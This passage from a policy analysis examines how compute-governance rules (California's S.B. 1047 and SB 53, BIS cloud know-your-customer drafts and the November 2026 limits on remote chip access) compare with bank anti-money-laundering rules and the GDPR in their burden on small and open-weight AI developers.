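CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, gave January 2026 as the date when operators would need their procedures in place.

### What the bill's opponents objected to

Most of the public argument was about the duties on developers. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model, or versions other people made from it, from causing mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* also lists yearly audits and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to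 the public, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, and 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, those fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Open developers most feared the duty covering other people's versions of their models. Meta might have stopped publishing its largest models if it could be liable for what someone else did with one. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that a compulsory "kill switch" would make people hesitate to build on models they had downloaded. The bill that passed was milder. Its definition of a full shutdown covered only copies that the developer controlled, so a volunteer's downloaded copy would have kept running.

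None of these objections applies to the identity checks, and the only shutdown in that part of the bill was of rented machines.

One company, Anthropic, did object to the checks themselves. In July 2024 it sent Wiener a list of amendments that would win its support, including one to delete the section on KYC for large purchases of cloud computing. Legislators kept the section. Anthropic rented its chips from Amazon and Google, so it would have been one of the few customers to go through the check. This case fits poorly with the theory that incumbents want KYC to burden smaller rivals, because those rivals were exempt.

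The checks would have required operators to judge what a customer intended to do, which is harder than counting chip-hours. A company could use 10^26 operations running a popular chatbot, without training anything, and would still have faced the check. If BIS had also finished its rule, a large foreign customer would have gone through two identity checks that required different records and had different deadlines.

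### The veto, and what replaced the bill

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed S.B. 1047 on 29 September 2024, mainly because it regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about actual risks.

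Newsom's criticism of size thresholds also applies to the checks on cluster customers, which relied on the same definition of a covered model, although he did not single out those checks. But a threshold is easier to defend for an identity check, which costs a customer spending $100 million almost nothing, than for a duty to prevent disasters.

Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It kept the 10^26 threshold, so the objection to regulating by size can't have been decisive on its own. The biggest change was in what developers above the threshold had to do. SB 53 requires them to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and to tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the maximum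 fine is $1 million per violation.

SB 53 dropped S.B. 1047's checks on cluster customers, along with its compulsory audits, both shutdown requirements and the duty to take reasonable care against disasters. California therefore regulates some developers of frontier models but does not require anyone to check who is renting the chips. SB 53 also revived the earlier bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but at first only set up a group to design it.

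### One small group under both texts

Suppose a group of five volunteers called Alder wants to adapt an open model. The group is not registered as a company and has $10,000 in donations. Two members, one in Texas and one in Germany, make the decisions. They plan to rent 16 H100s for a week at $2.50 per chip-hour, which would cost $6,720 and provide about 4 × 10^21 operations.

Alder's simplest option under the Commerce draft would have been for the Texan to open the account in her own name. The provider would have taken her details, checked that she was in the United States, and made no further checks. If her German colleague had then logged in from Berlin every day, the provider might reasonably have asked more questions.

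Opening the account in Alder's name would have been harder. BIS's definition of an "entity" included a "group", so an unregistered collective could be a customer. But the provider would have had to ask a foreign group which country's laws it was organised under, and Alder would have had no answer. The provider would also have asked who had "substantial control" of Alder. BIS was still inviting comments on what that meant, but the German volunteer probably had it, because he helps run the project. The provider would then have verified his identity and recorded his logins. The other three members only contribute code, so they probably would not have counted.

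Alder itself would not have had to report anything to the government, and its week of training used about 1/26,000 of the compute set as the interim threshold for the provider's reports.

The draft could have caused Alder much more trouble if it had let, say, a researcher in Brazil run her own software on its rented machines for free. The draft covered free services too, and an American who passed rented computing on to someone else could count as a reseller. Alder might then have needed its own identification programme and yearly certification, and faced the same fines as a cloud company for mistakes. Its best defence would have been that the draft defined an account as a "formal business relationship", which a favour between volunteers is not. BIS could have settled the question by adding one sentence to exempt people who share computing without charge.

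S.B. 1047 would have required nothing of Alder or of Larch, the startup with the $38 million chip bill. Alder would have needed to spend about 15,000 times as much before an operator had to identify it. Adapting someone else's covered model would have made Alder a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. Both groups could still have been harmed if the duties on developers had persuaded Meta to keep its next model private.

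## What similar rules did to small firms in banking and online services

Neither of the 2024 measures took effect, so nobody knows how they would have affected a group like Alder. BIS has required KYC procedures for some chip licences since January 2026, but that requirement is too new to show an effect on small firms. Two older sets of rules offer better evidence. American banks have had to check their customers for decades, and since May 2018 websites and app developers have had to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data.

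How far either case applies to compute depends on whether the rules bound small firms directly or bound their suppliers, since the effects on small firms may differ. It also depends on whether small firms were exempt, and whether the cost of complying was fixed or rose with the size of the business.

### What banks spend on checks

Egan and Heim's paper cites an estimate that in 2022 financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on complying with financial crime rules. The estimate came from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software, and it covers much more than identity checks. It is also a total, so it can't show whether the rules burdened small banks more than large ones.

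In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated what 11 banks and credit unions spent in 2018 on complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. The amounts ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. Compliance costs were about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest institutions and less than 1% at each of the three largest. On average, 29% of the money went on verifying customers' identities and 28% on reports to the government.

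If every bank divided its spending that way, identity checks cost the smallest banks about 0.6% of their operating expenses and the largest less than 0.3%. That difference would hardly put a small bank out of business.

Banks' compliance spending also varied for reasons other than size. ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (2020) lists a community bank that spent 0.4% of its expenses on compliance, less than the two largest banks, which spent 0.5% and 0.7%. At the other extreme, a large credit union spent 4.9%, according to Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks*. GAO attributed such differences partly to the banks' customers and procedures. It also warned that the 11 institutions it studied were not a representative sample.

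Surveys of community banks cover many more institutions but rely on bankers' own estimates. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) uses ten years of surveys by the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of state regulators where Siems is chief economist. Between 370 and 606 banks answered each year. The smallest quarter attributed 11% to 15.5% of their staff costs to regulation, depending on the year, while the largest quarter attributed 5.6% to 9.6%. The gap was statistically significant every year. Smaller banks also reported a heavier burden for data processing, accounting and consulting, but not consistently for legal costs.

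These figures cover all banking regulation. In a later survey by CSBS (2025), 268 banks attributed an average of 25% of their compliance costs to rules on money laundering. Applying that share to Siems's figures gives about 3% to 4% of staff costs at the smallest banks and 1.4% to 2.4% at the largest surveyed. The banks chose whether to take part, and bankers annoyed by regulation may be more likely to respond.

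Siems and his colleague Nathan Ross concluded that regulatory costs "behave more like a fixed overhead cost than a variable one", as quoted by Williams in the ABA Banking Journal. That seems too strong for customer checks. Among the banks GAO studied, the biggest spender paid about 1,500 times as much as the smallest, whereas a fixed cost would have been the same for both. Most of the cost probably rises with the number of customers, on top of a minimum that every bank must pay.

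Small banks don't seem to get better results for the extra money they spend. *Scale Matters*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, compared community banks' management ratings and found that top ratings tended to be more common among the larger banks.

The number of American commercial banks fell from 5,338 in 2015 to 3,914 in 2024. Siems thinks regulation may have hastened the decline, but his surveys measure costs, not the reasons banks closed or merged. Banks had been merging for decades, partly because states and Congress had relaxed limits on where they could open branches.

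### How banks' caution affects their customers

A small business can suffer from a bank's duties even if the bank pays for all the checks. Money transmitters, which send money at home or abroad for their customers, are an example. Many are small, and banks often regard them as risky because they handle other people's money. They have their own duties under the Bank Secrecy Act, but they also need a bank willing to serve them.

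GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) reports a survey of 86 banks that had money transmitters as customers. Between 2014 and 2016, 40 of them closed at least one such account for reasons related to money laundering. A common reason was that the customer hadn't supplied the information the bank needed. Such a customer has failed an ordinary check, whereas "de-risking" means dropping a whole class of customers to avoid checking them.

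An earlier GAO survey of banks near the Mexican border, published in 2018, found stronger evidence of de-risking. Nearly 80% of the banks limited or refused accounts for customers they considered high-risk, because those customers attracted closer attention from regulators. Neither result measures how many innocent businesses lost their accounts, or how many of those soon found another bank.

The banks' caution is understandable. Examiners cited about 23% of banks each year for breaking some part of the Bank Secrecy Act, though few of these violations involved a serious weakness in a bank's controls.

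In April 2026, FinCEN (2026), the Treasury bureau that enforces the act, proposed giving banks less reason to worry about technicalities. Under the proposal, once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain kinds of action only over the most serious deficiencies in how the bank ran it. That might persuade some banks to keep customers they would otherwise drop out of fear, but it would not help customers whose business is worth less to the bank than the cost of checking them.

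### The GDPR and web technology companies

Most websites rely on other companies to sell advertising space, count visitors or play videos. These vendors often collect personal data, so the GDPR gave websites a reason to use fewer of them. A website that broke the law could be fined up to 4% of its worldwide revenue.

For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg recorded which vendors the home pages of more than 27,000 popular websites contacted. Their software opened each page 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France. The average site used 14.5 vendors just before regulators could start enforcing the law and 12.4 a week afterwards, a fall of 15%.

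Small vendors lost more than large ones. The economists measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage market share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four firms of equal size score 2,500. The index for all vendors rose from 146 to 171, or 17%. The scores are low because the calculation treats advertising firms, video hosts and many others as a single market. Among advertising vendors alone, the index rose 25%.

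Google and Facebook accounted for the whole increase in concentration. Excluding them, concentration fell by 6%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. They may have thought Google was better at obeying the law, or they may have found its service more useful.

By the end of the year, both the number of vendors per site and overall concentration had returned to roughly where they started. Advertising was an exception, with 6% fewer vendors per site and 6% higher concentration than before the law. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have brought vendors back because they saw no sign of punishment. A strictly enforced law might have harmed competition for longer.

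The study also has no control group, because the GDPR affected websites all over the world. Vendor use had grown by 6% in the year before the law and would probably have kept growing without it, which makes the later figures hard to interpret. The drop in the first week is much better evidence, since three quarters of it happened within a few days of the deadline.

Vendors that help websites with privacy compliance did gain. Websites' use of them rose by 124% by December, though from a base of only about one vendor for every 50 sites, and their market became more concentrated too.

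### The apps that disappeared

The duty fell more directly on app developers, who had to protect users' data, get consent to use it, and let people see or delete it. The GDPR exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from some record-keeping, but only if they handle personal data occasionally and at low risk, so the exemption rarely helps developers whose apps collect data every day.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but around 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. About a third of all available apps disappeared within a few quarters, but they had accounted for only about 3% of total usage.

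The fall in new apps may have mattered more. Developers launched 47% fewer after the law took effect, and the number that went on to reach 10,000 installations fell by 44%. If developers had given up only on their worst ideas, the number of popular apps should have fallen much less. Janßen and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law prevented both good and bad ones. In their model, the fall in new apps would eventually reduce consumers' benefit from apps by about a third.

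Kollnig and Binns (2022) argued in *Response* that the study attributed the effects of Google's own clean-up of its store to the GDPR. Google began removing outdated and low-quality apps at around the same time. The store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar fall in its total.

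This is a strong objection to the figure for apps that left. Janßen and colleagues looked for a comparison group and found that 42% of apps made in the EU disappeared within a year, against 38% to 50% in six other countries, including India and Japan. They took this to mean that the GDPR affected developers everywhere. But the rates would also be similar if Google had removed old apps everywhere. The apps that left had received few updates, which fits both explanations.

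The GDPR must have driven some apps off the market. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already built. The survey did not cover developers who had left the business.

Google's clean-up can't explain the whole fall in new apps, because the number of new apps on Apple's store also dropped by about half. Apple's drop may partly reflect its own policy, however, since it started rejecting many apps built from templates in 2017. The GDPR probably discouraged new apps, but 47% is best treated as an upper estimate.

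The law had some benefit for users. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about half before the law to 44% after it, though part of the fall continued an earlier trend.

### What investigators got from bank reports

Banks' spending on compliance did bring some public benefit. GAO also surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies, including the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration. More than 72% of them had used banks' reports between 2015 and 2018 to investigate money laundering or other crimes, such as drug trafficking and fraud. They most often found the reports useful for identifying new subjects or expanding ongoing investigations. In 2018, agencies with direct access to the database of reports searched it for about 133,000 cases, 31% more than in 2014.

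These figures show how often investigators used the reports, but not how many crimes the reports helped to solve. Still, they suggest that lighter rules would deprive investigators of information they use. Banks must generally report cash deposits above $10,000 and suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. Doubling both thresholds would have cut the number of cash reports in 2018 by 65% and suspicious-activity reports by 21%. Some industry associations wanted this reduction, while law-enforcement agencies feared losing information.

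Both small and large banks had to report. Exempting small banks would have saved them money, but criminals could then have moved their accounts to those banks.

### How closely compute rules resemble these cases

| Rule | Who has the duty | Are small firms exempt? | Is the cost fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Secrecy Act | The bank, and some of its customers | No | Partly |
| GDPR, for web vendors | Websites and their vendors | From very little | Partly |
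| GDPR, for apps | The developer | From very little | Partly, and some developers also lost advertising revenue |
| Egan and Heim's KYC scheme | The compute provider | Customers below the threshold are exempt from the full check | Mostly, for the customer |
| Commerce's 2024 draft | The compute provider | No | Partly |
| A licence to train | The developer | Depends on the threshold | Mostly, if it requires the same tests of everyone |

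The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule is the closest parallel to banking, because it would have required small hosting companies to check their customers much as small banks do. The department estimated that this would cost each provider $11,000 to $93,000 a year, which is 1.1% to 9.3% of expenses for a hosting company that spends $1 million a year. The lower percentage is close to the share GAO found at banks, but the higher one could drive some companies out of the market. Open-source developers who rent from small providers would then have fewer to choose from.

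De-risking is also a realistic danger under that draft. Banks drop money transmitters because the accounts earn little and could get the bank into trouble, and a foreign student's account for renting one chip has the same drawbacks for a cloud provider. Losing a cloud account is usually less serious than losing a bank account, because a developer may be able to use a university's machines or buy a chip. But if every American provider faced the same fines, many might refuse the same people.

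Egan and Heim's scheme would give providers much less reason to turn customers away, because anyone who needed the full check would usually be paying tens of millions of dollars. A university with donated chips is the exception, and a provider might end the donation.

The evidence from apps applies better to a licence for developers than to KYC. Like the GDPR, a licence with a low threshold would impose costs on people before they knew whether their work would succeed. Volunteers might give up sooner than app developers did, because they have no sales to lose. The comparison is poor for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, however, because the GDPR applied even to someone who built an app alone in a weekend, while training a model with that much compute takes an enormous number of chips.

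Open developers could face the same problem as the web vendors even if they were exempt. If a law made hospitals and banks responsible for the safety of any model they used, they might choose one from Google or OpenAI because it came with a contract and a compliance department, much as websites kept Google's advertising platform. An identity check on people who rent chips would not have this effect, because it would give a hospital no new reason to care who trained the model.

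Investigators' use of bank reports is an encouraging precedent for supporters of KYC, but reports about compute might be harder to use. A bank's report describes a payment that investigators can often connect to a suspected crime. A report that one of Larch's directors held a post at a Chinese university would not describe a crime, so officials would need another way to tell whether it mattered.

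Licences would also add the cost of waiting for approval, which these figures don't include. Banks don't need the government's approval for each new customer, and the GDPR doesn't make developers wait for permission to launch an app. A 30-day review could cost Larch $14.4 million, on top of any compliance costs like those that banks and app developers paid.

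## What US limits on rented chips mean for open-weight developers

American export controls already require government permission before certain developers can use large amounts of compute. They mainly affect Chinese companies, which publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Since 19 November 2026, the controls have covered rented chips as well as shipped ones, making them the closest thing to compute licensing now in force.

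The export rules have a different purpose from the licences Altman and Microsoft proposed. A developer could have earned one of those licences by showing that its models were safe, but the export rules depend on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese laboratory can't escape them by making its models safer.

### From shipped chips to rented ones

BIS advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). This is why Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to buy.

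The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to send advanced chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. It would also have controlled the export of some models, which BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) limited to "certain advanced closed-weight" ones trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such a model's secret weights to most countries, but not if it had published them for everyone. The rule therefore favoured open developers, although they fear that licences would burden them.

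The rule also included a new "red flag" for cloud companies, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). A red flag is BIS's term for a warning sign that a company should look into. This one applied when a cloud company helped a customer from outside the allied countries to train a controlled model. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, then either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. An open developer could presumably have replied that it planned to publish the weights.

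BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that the export category for model weights was also removed. Open models therefore lost their special treatment, but they no longer needed it.

BIS then relaxed one restriction and attached a KYC duty to it. Until January 2026 it presumed it would refuse any licence to send Nvidia's H200 chip to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200 and similar or weaker chips. The seller has to certify, among other things, that China will get no more than half as many of the chips as American customers do. An independent American laboratory has to test a sample from each shipment. The Chinese recipient has to use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep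 unauthorised users from reaching the chips over a network, and the licence application must describe those procedures.

The seller must also give BIS a list of remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are. BIS's explanation mentions no minimum size, so if a data centre in Shanghai planned to rent a few H200s to a university group, the seller would apparently have to name the group. BIS expected about 100 extra applications a year and 28 extra hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes per application. This estimate covers the exporters' forms but not the time that Chinese data centres would spend checking their customers.

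The same rule kept the presumption that licences would be refused when Chinese companies wanted the chips outside China. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that suppliers still needed licences for such sales, and *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the requirement applies in every country outside the United States. A Chinese laboratory therefore had little chance of owning H200s abroad, though it could rent them there and could hope to use them at home.

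The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would address chip rental directly by letting BIS regulate the use of a controlled chip over a network much as it regulates a shipment. Introl noted that month that some chips could now go to China, while cloud access to them faced tighter limits. The Senate had not passed the bill when BIS acted on its own in November.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

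Without the new law, BIS used its existing power over the movement of goods. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the party moving them knows they will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power. The same rule applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China.

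Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the rule as a limit on data centres in embargoed countries. The rule's text is broader, because it applies based on where the customer is headquartered, wherever the data centre is. However, a chip that stays in the United States is never exported, so the rule seems not to cover a data centre in Virginia, even one with a large Chinese customer. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS cover that customer, whereas the Cloud Security Act would only let the provider report its suspicions.

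Whoever sells, ships or transfers the hardware must apply for any licence required, not the developer who rents the chips. If a data centre later takes on a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator may need a licence even if it had no part in the original sale. Export law often exempts products built abroad with only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster explain that this rule doesn't exempt servers built that way.

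"Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and deliberately ignoring the facts is no defence, as in BIS's 2024 draft. A Thai data-centre operator that never asked who owned its biggest tenant would therefore be taking a risk. BIS also explicitly says that data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control, which amounts to a KYC duty.

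Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". In May, by contrast, BIS said that genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise obeying the rules did not have to stop using chips already in use. Morrison Foerster warns that the new rule also contains "contestable" claims about whether some earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal.

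BIS will consider each application individually, which is more lenient than its presumption against Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad. There is also an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. This helps Alibaba, which has a large online shopping business, more than Moonshot, which mostly builds models. But Alibaba can't use the exemption to train a language model, so the data centre's operator has to know what the chips are being used for as well as who is paying for them.

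The rule now also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whether or not the customer is Chinese, because BIS sees a higher risk that someone there will pass the chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files reports.

The rule took effect before the public could comment on it. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details. BIS said in its announcement that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

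### What 12 million TPP can train

A "significant volume" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, this gives:

989 × 16 = about 15,800

The chip does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same. This avoids the ambiguity in S.B. 1047's threshold for clusters.

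Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. If 760 H100s run for 90 days at 40% utilisation, they perform:

760 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the largest K2-Horizon model took slightly less compute than training Moonshot's Kimi K2. Renting chips for that much compute would cost about $4.5 million at October's average price of $2.74 per chip-hour.

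Because TPP measures speed, the rule does not limit total compute, and a laboratory could stay just below the threshold and train for as long as it liked. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips in about 57 days. On 760 similar chips, this would have taken five months. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have taken a year, and Kimi K3 at least as long. A year is a long time to wait for one training run, especially if it might fail. The threshold does leave room for experiments, fine-tuning and smaller models.

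An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between buildings. "Linked data centres" count as one if they share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. Two sites with 400 H100s each would be over the limit if the operator ran them that way and rented all the chips to Chinese companies.

It is less clear how to count several small customers. If ten Chinese startups each rent 80 H100s at the same site, none comes near the threshold, but together they use 800 chips. Wiley Rein describe the threshold as applying to computing power for "an entity", which suggests counting each customer separately. Morrison Foerster refer to "companies" and advise operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, which suggests adding them up. They call the method of adding up a key issue for comments. If BIS counts all the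 customers together, the operator might turn away a startup because of how many chips the others use.

### How much Chinese laboratories depended on renting

There seems to be no reliable public total for the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad, only separate reports. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with Moonshot's plans, who said the company expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The newspaper also mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, Malaysia. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, sold Chinese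 companies remote access to American chips. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

These are allegations or the accounts of unnamed people, and $12 billion in deals would not show how many of the chips served Chinese laboratories. A more independent clue comes from the rental market, where Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to the Business Times. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The price could have fallen for other reasons, such as new supply, but the data centres probably would not have sought replacements unless their Chinese customers had been important.

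Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of overseas computing, but the rule allows up to 760 H100s at a data centre without a licence and more with one. Moonshot may also be able to rent H200s inside China. It has some reason to exaggerate the damage while BIS is taking comments, but also a reason to play it down, since its customers and investors might worry.

The delay at Z.AI, another Chinese laboratory that has published model weights, is more concrete, but the November rule did not cause it. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of the newspaper's sources blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic built and no export licence would remove. The source thought the new chip rule could further delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

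Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, on 23 November. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. Scarce chips give a laboratory a strong reason to look for such savings, but every developer wants cheaper training, so it's hard to tell how much of the progress came from the controls.

### Open releases under the earlier controls

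The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese laboratories have kept publishing stronger models. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and V4 in 2026. Moonshot released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. That month, Chow (2026) reported in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that Chinese advances had put American rivals under more pressure and left the US government to choose a direction for its AI policy.

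Chinese laboratories achieved their results under chip controls with large gaps, so those results don't show that chip restrictions are unimportant to open developers. Until autumn 2023, Nvidia could legally sell China the H800 chips that DeepSeek used for V3. Other laboratories could still rent chips abroad. BIS has now partly closed one of these gaps.

The laboratories themselves say that a shortage of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on shipping advanced chips was. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model knew less about the world than the best closed models because the company had trained it with less compute. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's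 compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. DeepSeek's explanation is fairly convincing because it concerns a specific weakness in its own model, although a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for any laboratory that is behind.

Publishing the weights gives a Chinese laboratory some protection from the new rule. The threshold applies to running a model as well as to training it, and serving millions of users takes many chips. The owner of a closed model has to find those chips itself. But if Moonshot can't rent enough, an American cloud company can download K3 and run it for its own customers without giving any Chinese company access to its chips. People could keep using the model, though Moonshot might earn much less from it.

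### Losing access and filling in forms

Export controls can harm a developer by denying it chips or by making it prove that it is entitled to them. Almost all the evidence about Chinese laboratories concerns the denial of chips.

Suppose Larch, the imaginary startup, rents its 8,000 H100s from a Malaysian company. The chips have a combined TPP of about 127 million, more than ten times the threshold. The Malaysian company asks who owns Larch and where its parent is. Larch replies that it is an independent American company and sends the same ownership documents that its bank has. The rental requires no licence, although the Malaysian company may need one to import the chips.

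If Larch belonged to a company in Beijing, it would fill in the same form and send the same kind of documents, but the Malaysian company would then need a licence because of Larch's ownership. BIS might refuse to grant one, and Larch could lose its training run. A year's delay to Moonshot's next model would therefore not be a measure of how much identity checks burden open developers.

The rule could make the checks more harmful in borderline cases. Suppose a Canadian startup that publishes its models has a Chinese investor with a 10% stake. The investor is not its parent, so the licence requirement shouldn't apply. The operator still has to look into the stake, and it could lose its supply of chips if it makes a mistake, so it might prefer a customer without Chinese investors. Banks treated money transmitters the same way, a practice known as "de-risking". The warning about earlier rentals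 makes such refusals more likely, because operators who relied on BIS's old advice have just learned that BIS may take a different view. The rule is about two weeks old, so nobody has had time to measure these refusals.

BIS has also warned countries that tolerate evasion that it would consider restricting imports from them or requiring more licences for chips. A government facing that threat may well order its own checks, and the Business Times reported that Malaysia would alert data centres to companies on American blacklists. A data centre in Johor could therefore question a developer even where no American rule required it to.

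BIS's November rule is much broader than the ban Heim and Egan recommended in 2023, which would have covered only Entity List organisations and started at 10^26 FLOP. The rule restricts every company with a Chinese parent, starting at an amount of computing power that would take about ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. It is milder than the blanket ban Heim and Egan opposed but, like that ban, it could drive customers to Chinese chips.

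### Open developers outside China

The threshold would exempt fewer open developers than one might expect. The table below gives the TPP of the clusters used to train some open models. It counts every chip as an H100, which is a close enough approximation for every cluster listed.

| Project | Chips at the peak | Total TPP | Compared with the 12 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, Stanford and others | 16 | 0.25 million | 2% |
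| INTELLECT-1, volunteers | 112, on three continents | 1.8 million | 15% |
| OLMo 2 32B, Allen Institute for AI | 1,280 | 20 million | 1.7 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 | 32 million | 2.7 times |
| Apertus 70B, Swiss universities | 4,096 | 65 million | 5.4 times |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | 16,000 | 253 million | 21 times |

The Swiss universities and the Allen Institute both used clusters well above the threshold, but they are exempt because they aren't Chinese. A government that applied the same threshold to everyone would need to license academic projects that none of the American bills described so far would affect. Volunteers and people who adapt models would still not need a licence, even if their parent organisation were Chinese, provided that BIS counted each customer separately.

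The licences for five extra countries are a more immediate problem for open developers who have no connection with China. AI Singapore, a national research programme, publishes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages. If it wants to buy advanced chips for a machine in Singapore, its supplier now needs a licence. It can still rent from Amazon's data centre there, because Amazon is headquartered in the US and can import chips without a licence, while a Singaporean cloud company has to wait for one.

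This licence clearly favours some established companies, but it selects them by nationality, so a small American cloud company gets the same exemption as Amazon. Because the largest cloud companies are American, the exemption will probably strengthen them most. Open developers in those countries could have fewer providers to choose from, even as chips that Chinese customers had been renting become available.

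The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have restricted small buyers less. Its exception for small orders let a supplier send each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s. A university in Thailand could have used that exception, although Chinese companies could not. Morrison Foerster says that BIS removed several of the rule's exceptions and kept one for manufacturing, so the exception for small orders appears to have gone. If so, a Thai university that wants 64 H100s would need its supplier to get a licence, even though a Chinese company may rent more than ten times as many without one.

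Developers elsewhere also build on models from the Chinese laboratories. The s1 team started from an Alibaba model, and nearly 200 American startups told President Trump in July that losing Chinese open models would raise their costs. If limits on rented chips led Moonshot to release a major model every year instead of every six months, those startups would have half as many new Moonshot models to adapt, even though they had not been subject to any checks themselves. They could switch to American open models, but the strongest open models are mostly Chinese, so in the short term they might have to accept a weaker model or pay for a closed one.

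Open developers who want to change the rule have until 19 January to tell BIS. They could ask it to restore the exception for small orders in the five countries and to confirm that it will count each Chinese customer separately. Neither change would let a large Chinese laboratory rent more than 760 H100s at one site without a licence, though BIS would have to watch for companies that split one large customer into several small ones.

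## Whether the checks would stop dangerous uses

An identity check that costs a university group $2,000 in time isn't worthwhile if it catches nobody dangerous. How much it can catch depends on the danger. A cloud company can easily notice a job that uses thousands of chips for weeks, but it learns almost nothing from a short job on a few chips.

### Which dangers a cloud company could notice

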